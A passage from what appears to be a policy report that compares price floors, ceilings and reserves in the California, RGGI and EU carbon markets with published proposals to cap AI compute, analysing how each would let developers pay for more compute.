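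With so much uncertainty and so little response, the price was very unlikely to settle between the floor and the state's reserve of extra permits. Borenstein and colleagues put the probability of that at 0.9%, compared with 95.1% for a price at or near the floor, 2.9% for a price within the reserve's range and 1.1% for a price above it. The floor was so likely because the cap was loose, but a tighter cap would not have made a price between the floor and the reserve likely. The researchers tried every whole number of permits from 2,000 million to 3,000 million, and the highest chance they found of such a price was 8.1%.

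California's other climate policies made a price between the floor and the ceiling even less likely. Fuel-economy standards and quotas for renewable electricity require many of the cuts that firms would otherwise make when permits became expensive, so emissions respond less to the price. Without those policies, the chance of a price in between would have been 8.3%. The team also studied an extension of the market to 2030, with a tighter cap and an assumed ceiling of $85 in 2015 dollars. They found a 46% chance that the price would be at the floor, a 34% chance that it would be at the ceiling and a 20% chance that it would be in between.

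A collar in a market like this behaves much like a tax with two possible rates. The same would be true of compute if the regulator's possible error in forecasting demand were large compared with how much developers would cut back as permit prices rose. For example, if the forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and doubling the permit price reduced demand by a tenth, the price would nearly always be at the floor or the ceiling.

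### Saving permits for later

Most carbon markets let firms bank unused permits, which means saving them for a later year. Banking links today's price to the price firms expect in the future. A firm that expects a permit to be worth $42 next year, and could earn 5% interest on its money, won't sell one today for less than $40.

Firms could not carry permits from the EU carbon market's first trading period (2005 to 2007) into the second, so when it became clear that governments had issued too many, the price of the leftover permits fell almost to zero.

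Stranlund, Murphy and Spraggon (2014), in *Price Controls and Banking in Emissions Trading*, tested banking and price controls in laboratory markets. Each policy made prices steadier. With banking alone, prices started high and fell over time. Adding price controls lowered initial prices and reduced volatility further. But both policies, separately or together, made emissions vary more between periods.

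Those swings matter if harm depends on each period's emissions and rises ever more steeply with them. In the three-case example, where marginal harm equals the number of units used, using 50 units in each of two years causes harm of 2,500. Using the same total as 40 units in one year and 60 in the next causes harm of 2,600. The difference hardly matters for carbon dioxide, because a tonne does about the same damage whichever year it is emitted. It could matter a great deal for compute, because a developer could save permits for several years and use them all on one enormous training run. A regulator worried about the largest runs would therefore have to restrict banking.

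Banking also weakens the effect of a price floor. The Congressional Budget Office's *Managing Allowance Prices in a Cap-and-Trade Program* projected that a floor would raise prices in the near term, but probably not reduce total emissions over the life of the policy. Firms would cut emissions more in the early years, save the spare permits and use them later. To lower the total, the regulator has to cancel the permits it withdraws.

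Banking creates a different risk at the ceiling. If firms expect the ceiling to rise faster than the rate of interest, they can profit by buying permits at this year's ceiling and keeping them. If the regulator sells unlimited permits at that price, firms could stockpile many more than they currently need. A regulator can prevent this by selling the extra permits only to firms that need them for emissions they have already produced, as California's rules do.

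### California

California has the most complete collar of the large carbon markets. Its market opened in 2013, has shared auctions with Québec's since 2014 and covers about 80% of the state's emissions, according to the California Air Resources Board's *CARB adopts updates to California’s Cap-and Invest Program to support affordability*. The state maintains the floor by refusing to sell new permits below a minimum auction price, which is $27.94 in 2026, rather than by buying permits back. There are two reserve tiers above the floor, at about $65 and $84, and a ceiling of $102.52. All these prices rise each year by 5% plus inflation.

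The state took the reserve permits from the original cap, so selling all of them would not have exceeded it. It set aside about 122 million (5%) of the roughly 2,509 million permits for the first eight years and offered them in equal parts at $40, $45 and $50 (in 2013). At first, nothing stopped the price from rising once the reserve ran out. A 2017 law added the ceiling, a price at which the state must sell as many extra permits as firms need to cover their emissions.

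The same law requires the state to spend the revenue from the extra permits on cutting emissions elsewhere, by at least one tonne per permit. California's ceiling therefore comes with a make-good rule, a duty to offset the overshoot later, which falls on the state instead of the firm. The rule could be hard to carry out. Firms would buy at the ceiling only if further cuts of their own cost more than $102.52 a tonne. The state would then have to find equally large cuts that cost no more than that and would not have happened anyway.

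California has never had to hold down permit prices by selling from its reserve. Auction prices peaked at about $42 in February 2024, when permits in the lowest reserve tier were priced at about $56, so firms had no reason to buy them. The California Air Resources Board's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025) provides for a reserve sale after any quarter in which the auction price reaches 60% of the lowest tier's price, a threshold that is now about $39. It also schedules a sale every September, shortly before firms have to hand in permits. The state cancels a sale if no bidder qualifies, according to the Board's *Reserve Sale Information*.

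The price has been at or near the floor much more often than the ceiling. Borenstein and colleagues found that it averaged only 67 cents above the floor in the 21 quarterly auctions up to the end of 2017. Some permits went unsold in five of those auctions, from February 2016 to February 2017. The price fell to the floor again in the second quarter of 2025, when the market faced legal and regulatory challenges, and in February 2026. S&P Global's *Platts Energy Transition Highlights* (2026) reports that permits left over from 2025 helped to cause the February fall, because the state put them back on sale in that auction.

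California's floor delays the supply of permits but does not by itself cancel it. Permits that stay unsold for two years move to the reserve, where firms can still buy them if the price rises far enough. A permit that moves from an auction at $28 to a reserve tier at $65 may never be used, but the state has not guaranteed that.

California also let emissions exceed its cap through offsets. Firms could cover up to 8% of their emissions with them, which would have allowed as much as 218 million tonnes above the cap over the first eight years, although Borenstein and colleagues expected much lower use. A 2025 law closed this gap by requiring the state to remove one permit from future budgets for each offset a firm uses, according to ICAP, a partnership of governments that run carbon markets.

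The state has also tightened the cap. Rules in force since September 2026 remove about 118 million permits from the budgets for 2027 to 2030. Mondaq's *California's Cap-and-Invest Overhaul and the Expansion of North America's Largest Carbon Market* puts the total budget for 2027 to 2045 at 2.1 billion permits, compared with 3.1 billion under the old rules. Prices responded only modestly. In the November auction, California and Québec sold 49.4 million current permits at $32.88, according to the Ministère de l'Environnement's *Results of the November 18, 2026 Québec and California Carbon Markets Auction* (2026). That was 40 cents more than in August and less than a third of the ceiling.

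### The northeastern United States

The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, or RGGI, is a carbon market for power plants in a group of northeastern states. Unlike California's market, it has sold permits beyond its cap several times.

Emissions turned out far lower than the states had expected, and auction prices stayed at or very near the price floor from September 2009 until the states finished a review of the rules in early 2013. The states then retired the unsold permits and cut the cap for 2014 by 45%, to 91 million short tons. In this case the floor permanently removed permits from circulation, but only because the states later decided not to offer them again.

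The review also created a cost containment reserve, a limited stock of permits on top of the cap that the states release during an auction if bids would otherwise push the price above a trigger. In March 2014 firms bought all 5 million permits in the reserve at $4 each. In September 2015 they bought all of that year's reserve of 10 million at $6.02 each. Prices then fell, and the states sold no more from the reserve until December 2021, when firms bought about 3.9 million permits at the new trigger price of $13. The states released another part of the reserve in December 2023. In March 2024 and March 2025, the reserve of about 8 million permits sold out at the first auction of the year.

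These releases add up to roughly 40 million permits. In the first auctions of 2024 and 2025, the price ended above the trigger, at about $16.00 and $19.76, because demand remained after the reserve was empty. A safety valve would have held the price at the trigger in both auctions by selling more permits.

It's harder to say how much the releases added to emissions. In 2014 and 2015 power plants emitted less than the cap allowed, so firms saved many of the extra permits. The states reduced the caps for 2021 to 2025 by about 19 million permits a year to make up for permits firms had saved, including leftovers from those first releases. This amounted to a collective make-good rule, though the states had not promised it when they sold the permits. The more recent releases have raised the total firms may emit, and the states would have to lower future caps to make a comparable correction.

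Reserves that open when an auction price reaches a trigger may have another problem. The extra permits appear only if bids are high enough, so large buyers may bid more to release them. Economic theory shows that the reserve can then raise the auction price and firms' costs, the reverse of its purpose. In a compute market with five or six large developers, each would have much more influence over the trigger than a bidder in RGGI, which has dozens of bidders.

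RGGI also has an emissions containment reserve, which reduces the supply of permits when prices are low. Since 2021, most of its states have been ready to withhold up to 10% of their permits permanently if the auction price falls below a trigger that started at $6 and rises by 7% a year. The reserve works as a gradual price floor, since it removes some permits well before the price falls to the auction minimum of less than $3. Prices have stayed above the trigger, so the states have never withheld any permits under the rule. In 2025 they decided to abolish the reserve from 2027, raise the auction minimum to $9, and split the cost containment reserve into two tiers, at $19.50 and $29.25.

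### The European Union

Of the three markets, the EU's is the closest to a hard cap. It has no price floor and no price at which a firm can pay to exceed the cap. A firm that hands in too few permits pays a penalty of €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation since 2013, and must still hand in the missing permits the following year.

Without the second duty, no firm would pay more than €100 for a permit, and the penalty would act as a price ceiling. With the make-good rule, a firm that expects permits to cost €70 next year faces a total bill of about €170 for each missing tonne. It would rather buy a permit at any price below that, and the total bill rises with the expected price. The penalty did not hold the market price down when it first passed €100, in February 2023.

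California and RGGI use tougher versions of the rule. A Californian firm that misses its deadline owes four permits for each one it lacked, and a RGGI power plant owes three. These rules protect the cap as long as firms can get the permits later and governments collect them. None of the three markets has had a large share of firms fall short at the same time.

The main problem in the EU's carbon market has been low prices. Borenstein and colleagues report that the price fell from more than €20 in early 2011 to less than €4 in 2013. A recession and a generous supply of offsets had left firms with about 2 billion spare permits. The EU had no price floor to remove permits automatically, so it had to negotiate. It first postponed the sale of 900 million permits and then set up the market stability reserve, which began operating in 2019.

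The size of this reserve depends on how many permits firms have saved, not on their price. Under rules that the EU adopted in 2023, if firms hold more than about 1.1 billion spare permits, the EU withholds 24% of the number they hold from the coming auctions. If they hold fewer than 400 million, it adds 100 million to the auctions. It also cancels most of the permits in the reserve, and in 2023 it cancelled 2.5 billion of them. These cancellations lowered the total that firms could ever emit, which California's floor hasn't clearly done.

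The weakness of this design is that firms may be saving permits either because they have too many or because they expect a shortage. In the second case, withholding permits makes the shortage worse. Holt and Shobe's *Price and Quantity “Collars” for Stabilizing Emissions Allowance Prices* compared the EU's approach with a price collar in a laboratory experiment where participants earned real money by trading. The price collar increased the total gains from the market, but the quantity-based reserve did not produce a comparable improvement.

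The EU market does have one emergency rule for high prices. If the average price over six months is more than 2.4 times the average of the previous two years, the EU releases 75 million permits. This limits how fast the price can climb, but a slow rise to any level would never trigger it. With permits at about €70 in February 2026, the market was far from the trigger. Even so, S&P Global reports that Italy and Germany were then calling for an overhaul of the market because they believed it was hurting their industries.

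A second EU market, for road transport and heating fuel, is due to open in 2028 with a more conventional trigger. If the price stays above €45 (in 2020 prices) for two months, the EU will release 20 million permits, roughly 2% of one year's supply. Borenstein and colleagues' results for California suggest that such a small release might barely move the price, since drivers and households respond weakly to fuel costs in the short run.

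| Market | Floor reached? | Permits sold at a reserve or ceiling price | Did sales exceed the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Often, most recently in February 2026 | None known | No |
| RGGI | From 2009 to early 2013 | About 40 million by March 2025 | Yes, though later cuts in the cap recovered part of the early releases |
| EU | Has none | None | No |

No large carbon market has yet tested an unlimited ceiling. Evidence on how one works when prices reach it comes mostly from models, while evidence on floors and limited reserves comes from real sales. Emissions have fallen in all three markets, but much of that fall is due to cheap natural gas, renewable power and other policies, not the collars.

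### The dispute over the safety valve in US climate bills

Safety valves remain untested partly because of a political fight in the United States. In 2004 the economists Henry Jacoby and Denny Ellerman traced the idea to fears about the cost of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. They suggested using a safety valve in future carbon markets because it limits how expensive a cap can become. A price spike in RECLAIM, southern California's smog market, had recently led its regulator to suspend trading for power plants.

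Pizer also argued that if firms think the government will relax a cap that proves too expensive, they have a reason to make it look expensive, for example by delaying research or keeping old plants running. A published ceiling removes that incentive, because these tactics don't change the published price. The argument assumes the government will stick to the ceiling, which it might not do if firms lobbied to lower it.

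In 2007 Senators Jeff Bingaman and Arlen Specter proposed a national carbon market with a "safety valve", a price ceiling that would start at $12 a tonne and rise faster than inflation. Environmental groups objected that it would break the cap, because once the price reached the ceiling, firms could emit as much as they were willing to pay for and the country might miss its target. A low ceiling would also reduce the profits investors could expect from clean technology, which are highest when permits are expensive.

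*Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) reports that economists tended to favour prices, while environmental advocates wanted a clear limit on quantity. The disagreement was partly about the harm from each extra tonne of emissions. The economists' case relied on Pizer's flat marginal harm curve, but people who feared a climatic threshold, or wanted the United States to keep a promise to other countries, had reasons to care about total emissions.

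Murray and colleagues offered the limited reserve as a compromise. Firms would get relief from a price spike, and environmental groups would know the largest possible overshoot in advance. They also argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to caps because the models left out banking and borrowing. A firm that can move permits between years can protect itself against a temporary spike, so it needs a ceiling less.

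Burtraw, Palmer and Kahn (2010), in *A Symmetric Safety Valve*, answered the objection about emissions differently, by adding a price floor. In the three-case example with the cap at 50, a ceiling alone leaves use at 50 in the low and middle cases and raises it to 60 in the high case, so average use rises to 53.3. Adding a floor lowers use to 40 in the low case, which returns the average to 50. Total use can still exceed the cap in a particular year, but the collar does not raise it on average.

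Fell and Morgenstern (2009), in *Alternative Approaches to Cost Containment in a Cap-and-Trade System*, compared these policies for the United States after adjusting each to produce the same expected emissions over time. On that basis, a collar is cheaper than a ceiling alone, because the floor keeps firms making inexpensive cuts when the permit price would otherwise collapse. The floor also preserves some reward for clean investment when prices are low. Neither argument helps someone who thinks the total must never exceed the cap, since limiting average emissions doesn't prevent damage that comes from a single year of high emissions.

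By 2009 the leading bills had adopted both changes. Stocking lists their terms in a presentation on price ceilings. The Waxman–Markey bill had a reserve price of $28 and a floor of $10, both rising by 5% a year above inflation. The Kerry–Boxer bill started with the same figures, but its ceiling would have risen by 7% a year after 2017. Kerry–Lieberman, in 2010, had a ceiling of $25, rising by 5% a year, and a floor of $12, rising by 3%. All three relied on a limited reserve and would have set their floors through a minimum auction price. The House of Representatives passed Waxman–Markey in June 2009, but the Senate never voted on any of them.

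## Which proposals to limit AI compute let a developer pay for more?

People who want to limit AI compute have borrowed tradable permits from carbon markets, but not price collars. As of early December 2026, no published proposal appears to include a safety valve, which would let developers buy unlimited extra permits at a set price.

Several proposals let a developer pay for more compute by buying another holder's permit. The seller then has to use less, so total compute use stays the same, whereas buying a new permit from the regulator would raise it.

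Some of the proposals base the cap on something developers control, such as how much compute they used the year before or how many chips they own, so the total can also rise without any sale of new permits.

### Auctioned permits

The largest permit scheme appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group. The group recommends the course of action in the scenario but doesn't predict that governments will take it. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way), and it arrives later, in 2040.

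Participating countries limit the growth of robot and compute production to a factor of four a year. For 2032, the US cap is 80 million robots and as much compute as 5 billion H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a standard unit. Demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports that this dividend starts at $45,000 per person in 2032. That is roughly consistent with the permit price. At $200,000 each, 80 million robot permits would raise $16 trillion, or about $59,000 for each of some 270 million American adults, not counting revenue from compute permits.

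Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, say production can only double each year, not quadruple. Over five years, production could grow 1,024-fold under the fourfold limit and 32-fold under the twofold one. The fourfold figure is probably right, because it comes from the scenario's own text. Rodriguez and Cox may have confused the limit with economic growth, which reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, close to a doubling.

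The price of a robot permit looks low for the world the scenario describes. If a robot replaced three workers, one on each shift, who each earned $40,000 a year, it would save its owner $120,000 a year in wages. A five-year permit could then be worth much more than $200,000, even after the cost of the robot, unless competition from robots had already driven wages down.

Dividing the robot cap between countries would probably be harder than pricing it. Equal limits per person would shrink China's lead in robots. The United States would object to limits based on existing robot numbers, because they would preserve that lead. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. In US politics, one party might want a strict cap to protect jobs and the other a loose one to create wealth. These disputes could delay the whole agreement, so it might be wiser to leave robots out at first.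 But if robots and AI displaced many workers before 2032, a robot cap starting that year would come too late to soften the shock.

A company in this scheme can get more permits only by outbidding somebody else, so its payment doesn't raise the national total. The scenario relies on separate rules to prevent dangerous training, since 5 billion H100s could on paper carry out more than a million training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP in a year. Under those rules, governments monitor data centres for secret training of more capable models, and around 2035 they almost completely stop the development of more capable AI. Buying extra permits at a price ceiling would not exempt a company from these rules.

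The extra compute would matter if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a renewed race might begin with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as without the delay, and would therefore go faster. His group wants countries to be able to destroy the data centres built after the deal if the deal breaks down, and any overshoot would give them more to destroy.

Enforcement depends on finding the chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that countries could declare to each other, and that monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new one. Consumer chips are a possible gap. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the plan allows for a second permit market if production of consumer hardware seems likely to reach about twice its current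 level. Governments could cap ordinary consumer chips but exempt those redesigned to be useless for training, so a manufacturer that paid for the redesign could sell as many of them as it liked.

Christoph proposes a simpler auction in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 article for the World Economic Forum. A regulator would use compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes, and would cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, lower for those with better safeguards, that sets how many permits it needs for each unit of compute.

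This partly addresses the worry that a market would move permits to the developer with the worst security. If that developer's multiplier were 1.5, it would have to buy three permits for every two units of compute, but it could still outbid everyone else if it were rich enough.

The same number of permits can also cover different amounts of compute, depending on developers' multipliers. Suppose the regulator auctions 100 permits. If every developer has a multiplier of 1, the permits cover 100 units of compute. If they all improve their safeguards and the evaluators lower the multipliers to 0.8, the same permits cover 125 units. So developers can raise total compute by spending on safety, while the risk-weighted total stays at 100.

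That is a good trade if the multipliers are accurate. If the evaluators halved every multiplier when the risk per unit had fallen by only a fifth, developers could use 200 units, each with 80% of the original risk, and expected harm would rise by 60%. Developers would have a strong financial reason to push for such mistakes. Christoph compares the multipliers to the risk-weighted capital rules for banks, and acknowledges that those rules also involve trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement.

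Christoph mentions the early price crash in the EU's carbon market, but his scheme has no price floor. A minimum bid in the scheme's auctions would provide one.

### Caps that depend on developers' own choices

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, want permits for different reasons, to cut AI's energy use and to help academics and small companies compete. They expect a permit market to reward efficiency. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that US export rules kept from buying the best chips. They argue that the shortage pushed Chinese developers to find cheaper methods, and that DeepSeek matched leading models at a fraction of the usual training and inference cost.

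Their cap covers only inference, because they think a limit on all compute would be unrealistic and would damage research. It would still cover a lot of computation, since they estimate that OpenAI uses about $10^{27}$ FLOP a year to answer users' prompts.

A regulator would give each large company permits for electrical power, free of charge so that companies don't move abroad to avoid the cost. Company $i$ would receive

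$$
A_i = O_i \times B \times C_i
$$

permits. $O_i$ is the number of FLOP the company uses, $B$ is a benchmark for the power each FLOP should need, and $C_i$ is an adjustment that is normally 1 but could be lower for a company that broke the rules the year before. If the company actually needs $E_i$ of power per FLOP, its permits cover $A_i/E_i$ FLOP. Suppose it uses 100 units of computation and the benchmark is one permit per unit, so that it receives 100 permits. If its own systems need only 0.8 of a permit per unit, it has 20 permits left to sell or save for a later year.

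The total isn't really fixed, because the free allocation depends on the company's own use. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's method of basing allocations on a two-year rolling average of output. Under that method, if every company doubled its inference, each would eventually receive twice as many permits. Until then, a company short of permits would have to buy some from others. Over several years, the scheme limits power per FLOP more than it limits FLOP, much as a fuel-economy standard limits petrol per mile, not miles driven.

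Bornstein and Bedi expect total FLOP to fall as companies become more efficient and the benchmark comes down, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. If the benchmark and a company's power use per FLOP both fall by a tenth, the company's permits cover as many FLOP as before.

They also prove a theorem about how much a company would compute. In their model, a company that uses $x$ FLOP has an error of $1/x^k$, so more computation gives better answers, and it pays a running cost of $a$ per FLOP. The number $k$ sets how quickly extra computation reduces the error. With permits, the company can also buy or sell the right to one FLOP at a price $b$. Its best choices are

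$$
x_{\text{without}} = \left(\frac{k}{a}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}, \qquad x_{\text{with}} = \left(\frac{k}{a+b}\right)^{\frac{1}{k+1}}
$$

If $k$ is 1 and $a$ and $b$ are both 0.01, the company uses 10 units without permits and about 7.1 with them. It computes less because every FLOP also uses up a permit that it could have sold. As in the Roberts–Spence scheme, the number of permits it received doesn't affect how much it computes.

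The theorem assumes that a company can buy any number of permits at $b$. Suppose each company in the example received permits for only 5 units. Each would still want to use 7.1, so every company would be trying to buy about 2.1 units' worth and none would be selling. Someone would have to supply new permits at 0.01, as under a safety valve. Bornstein and Bedi don't intend this, since their description of cap-and-trade rules out creating new permits. Under a real cap the price would have to rise until companies wanted only as many permits as there were. With identical companies that each hold permits for $F$ units, the price would be

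$$
b = \frac{k}{F^{k+1}} - a
$$

which is 0.03 when $F$ is 5. If $F$ is 10 or more, the price is zero and the cap changes nothing. The theorem's promise of lower use therefore requires a cap that is tight enough to make permits scarce.

Their numerical test plots these formulas for different running costs, first with $b$ fixed at 0.01 and then with $b$ equal to the square root of $a$. Computation falls in every case, as it must whenever the permit price is above zero. Further plots show that a company can be better off under the scheme if it receives enough permits (more than about 8.3 units' worth in the example with $k$ equal to 1). Such a company gains by selling permits, at the buyers' expense. Companies as a group can't gain in this model, because without permits each was already using the amount of computation that suited it best. The case for the scheme therefore rests on benefits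 the model leaves out, such as lower emissions.

A regulator that wanted to slow the growth of AI capabilities would have another reason to hesitate, because the scheme rewards companies for getting more out of each FLOP. Better algorithms already weaken any limit that counts FLOP.

A cap set as a share of a company's compute also lets a developer pay for more research, by buying more compute overall. Larsen and Dean would limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute, and Rodriguez and Cox mention a similar idea of reserving 80% for customers and leaving 20% for research and development. Under the 15% limit, a company with 100 units of compute could use 15 for capabilities research, and if it bought enough chips to have 200 units, it could use 30. Each extra unit of research would require about 6.7 more units in total, but the company could use the other 5.7 to serve paying customers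 and might earn back much of the cost. A company that had been spending 64% of its compute on capabilities research, as in Larsen and Dean's breakdown, could do as much of it as before once its total compute had grown a little more than fourfold.

This may matter less for a temporary measure. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. They don't expect the delay alone to keep AI under human control, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable.

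### Company limits without trading

Bornstein, Bedi and Christoph all treat trading as an advantage. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, thinks permits suit carbon better than AI, because a FLOP that a leading company uses for frontier research isn't equivalent to one that a startup uses.

Calero would instead limit the compute that each company can use for research and development in a year. The limit would cover failed runs, synthetic data and any outside computing that the company controls and learns from. Companies close to the limit would pay a tax at a rate that rises with use, while small developers would use too little compute to be taxed. A separate cap would limit each training run, because a company could otherwise put all its research compute for the year into a single enormous run. A company's final training run seems to take only about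 a tenth of its research compute, although this figure rests mainly on an estimate for one company in one year.

Under this plan, a company can pay for more compute only up to the limit, and the tax makes the last units before the limit more expensive. A company can get a higher limit if the regulator approves its safety case, a documented argument that it can manage the risks of faster progress. Safety work also brings more compute under Christoph's multipliers, but under this plan a regulator decides case by case, and a company can't buy a higher limit from a competitor.

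The plan doesn't cap the industry's total compute, because each company has its own limit. If the limit were 100 units, five companies could use 500, and a sixth could bring the total to 600. Calero would count related companies together to prevent a company from getting around its limit by splitting in two. Company limits would also slow the leaders without slowing the companies behind them, so more developers might reach the frontier. Calero accepts that slowing the development of better algorithms may also require a cap on the whole field, since better algorithms spread between companies.

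Companies could also disguise research as inference. An auditor could roughly estimate research compute by subtracting the compute used for customers from all the compute the company owns, but this works only if the company reports customer use honestly. A single huge training run is harder to disguise, which is another reason for the separate cap on runs.

### Limits that nobody can buy out of

Treaty proposals generally set a limit without issuing permits. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted an international treaty that would prohibit anyone from developing an AI system with more than an agreed amount of compute. The treaty would not limit the number of systems, but because it sets a hard cap for each one, a developer that reached the cap could not go further by buying a competitor's unused compute.

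The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a stricter agreement, which Larsen and Dean call Plan S. They name it and the AI Futures Project's own plan as possible long-term successors to their 15% cap. *AI 2040* describes Plan S as a nearly complete pause of unspecified length, with AI research banned in all major countries and progress at least ten times slower, so no company could pay to continue.

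That estimate of the slowdown may be too optimistic. Someone would have to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science, and catching small secret projects might require intrusive surveillance. A pause could also be less popular because it would forgo much of the economic growth that funds the dividend in *AI 2040*. The weakness of the permit scheme, by contrast, is that it lets the stock of compute grow very large while the agreement lasts.

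Another approach is to build the limit into the hardware, using chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones. Rodriguez and Cox list devices that Kokotajlo wants engineers to develop, including kits for converting existing data centres to inference-only use. The owner of a converted data centre could serve more customers but couldn't switch the chips back to training when training became more profitable. The limit would be only as reliable as the locks that prevent training, and governments would still need to cap or track unconverted chips.

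Such chips could also contribute indirectly to training, since companies train new models on answers from earlier ones. Larsen and Dean's accounting method therefore separates the customer answers that are later used in training. A limit on training hardware would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a company could generate the data on unrestricted chips and use its few remaining training chips more effectively.

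### Fines that act as price ceilings

Penalties can act as a price ceiling even in a scheme that has no official one. Bornstein and Bedi would punish a company harshly for using more compute than its permits cover, and Christoph proposes random audits with escalating penalties. If the only penalty is a fine, a company will risk it whenever the expected fine is lower than the price of a permit, and total compute use will exceed the cap.

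A regulator could prevent this with a make-good rule like the one in the EU's carbon market, either deducting the overshoot from the company's next allocation or shutting down the chips involved. Neither Christoph nor Bornstein and Bedi propose such a rule. An escalating fine would eventually deter most companies, but a very rich one might keep paying for some time if it expected the extra compute to put it ahead of its competitors.

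| Proposal | Price ceiling | Price floor | Limited reserve | How the total could still rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2040* | None known | None known | None known | The agreed cap grows fourfold a year |
| Christoph | None | None | None | Safer developers need fewer permits per unit |
| Bornstein and Bedi | None | None | None | Free permits follow each company's use |
| Larsen and Dean | None | None | None | A company that buys more chips may do more research |
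| Calero | None | None, but a tax applies close to the limit | None | More companies reach the limit, or regulators approve safety cases |
| Miotti and Wasil | None | None | None | Developers train more systems below the limit |
| MIRI's Plan S | None | None | None | Governments end or loosen the pause |

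## How would a price ceiling and floor behave when demand for compute grows fast?

Demand for carbon permits changes fairly slowly, because power plants and vehicles last for decades. The value of compute can change much faster. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, reports that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At that pace, it would more than double in a year. Before that rise, the price had fallen by almost half, from $2.70–$3.40 in early 2023 to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

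### How soon the permit price would reach the ceiling

Suppose the price ceiling starts at $m$ times today's permit price, and that without a ceiling the permit price would grow by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years it would be $g^t$ times today's price, so it reaches the ceiling when $g^t=m$, or

$$
t=\frac{\ln m}{\ln g}
$$

If the permit price doubles every year, it reaches a ceiling of three times today's price after about 1.6 years, and developers start buying extra permits. It would reach a ceiling of ten times today's price after only 3.3 years.

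The permit price can also grow much faster than the value of compute, because a permit is worth only what remains of that value after the cost of the chips and power. Suppose an hour on an H100 costs $2.00 to provide and is worth $2.35 to the last user. A permit for that hour is then worth 35 cents. If the value of the hour rises by 30%, to about $3.05, the permit price triples to $1.05 and reaches a ceiling set at three times the original price.

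A shortage of chips pushes the permit price down. By March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, buyers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. If chips are scarcer than permits, permits are worth nothing and chip owners collect the high prices. The permit price could jump from zero once chip factories caught up with demand.

Once the price reaches the ceiling, further growth in demand pushes use above the cap. In the doubling example, permits would cost eight times today's price after three years without a ceiling. If a 1% increase in price reduces use by 1%, holding the price at three times today's level raises use to about 2.7 times the cap (8 divided by 3). If use responds half as strongly to price, it rises to 1.6 times the cap.

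A regulator could raise the ceiling by a set percentage each year, as California does. If the ceiling grows by a factor of $c$ a year, $\ln g$ in the formula becomes $\ln(g/c)$. The table assumes a starting ceiling of three times today's price. The 8% row roughly matches California's rule when inflation is 3%.

| Yearly rise in the ceiling | Years until reached if the permit price doubles yearly | Years until reached if it rises 40% yearly |
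|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 8% | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 3.8 | Never |
| 100% | Never | Never |

California's rule would therefore delay the first extra sales by only about ten weeks if the permit price doubled every year. A ceiling that rose by 50% a year would last longer. But if the permit price grew by only 20% a year, that ceiling would be about seven times the price after four years, and the cap would in practice be a hard one. Such a fast rise would also encourage stockpiling, so extra permits would have to expire quickly.

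Another option is to tie the ceiling to an index of demand, much as the EU's emergency rule compares recent permit prices with earlier ones. Even a price that doubled every year would not trigger that rule, because the six-month average would be about 2.2 times the earlier average, below the threshold of 2.4.

Choosing a good index is also hard. SemiAnalysis publishes a composite index of H100 rental prices that gives the most weight to the largest cloud companies. It went from $2.82 in January 2026 to $2.80 in March, while prices for one-year contracts rose from $1.50–2.05 to $2.00–2.70 and on-demand chips sold out. Cloud companies seldom change their posted prices, so in a shortage their chips sell out instead of getting more expensive. A ceiling tied to the composite index would have stayed flat through the shortage.

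Periodic reviews let the regulator use judgement, but a ceiling hides the price that permits would reach without it. Suppose the ceiling is three times the original price, and the price would double every year if there were no ceiling. After three years, the regulator sees permits selling at the ceiling and triples it, to nine times the original price. Without a ceiling the price would already have been eight times the original, so the new ceiling would last only about two months. To set a better one, the regulator would have to work out the hidden price from the number of extra permits it had sold.

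All of these adjustments aim to keep extra sales rare. In the Roberts–Spence scheme, however, the ceiling reflects marginal harm, so frequent sales at the ceiling would be consistent with the design. Growing demand justifies raising the ceiling only if the estimate of harm has also risen, which it may have if demand is growing because the models are more capable.

### What a constant cap allows as algorithms improve

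"Effective compute" is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms and data. A constant cap allows more effective compute every year, but estimates of how much more vary widely.

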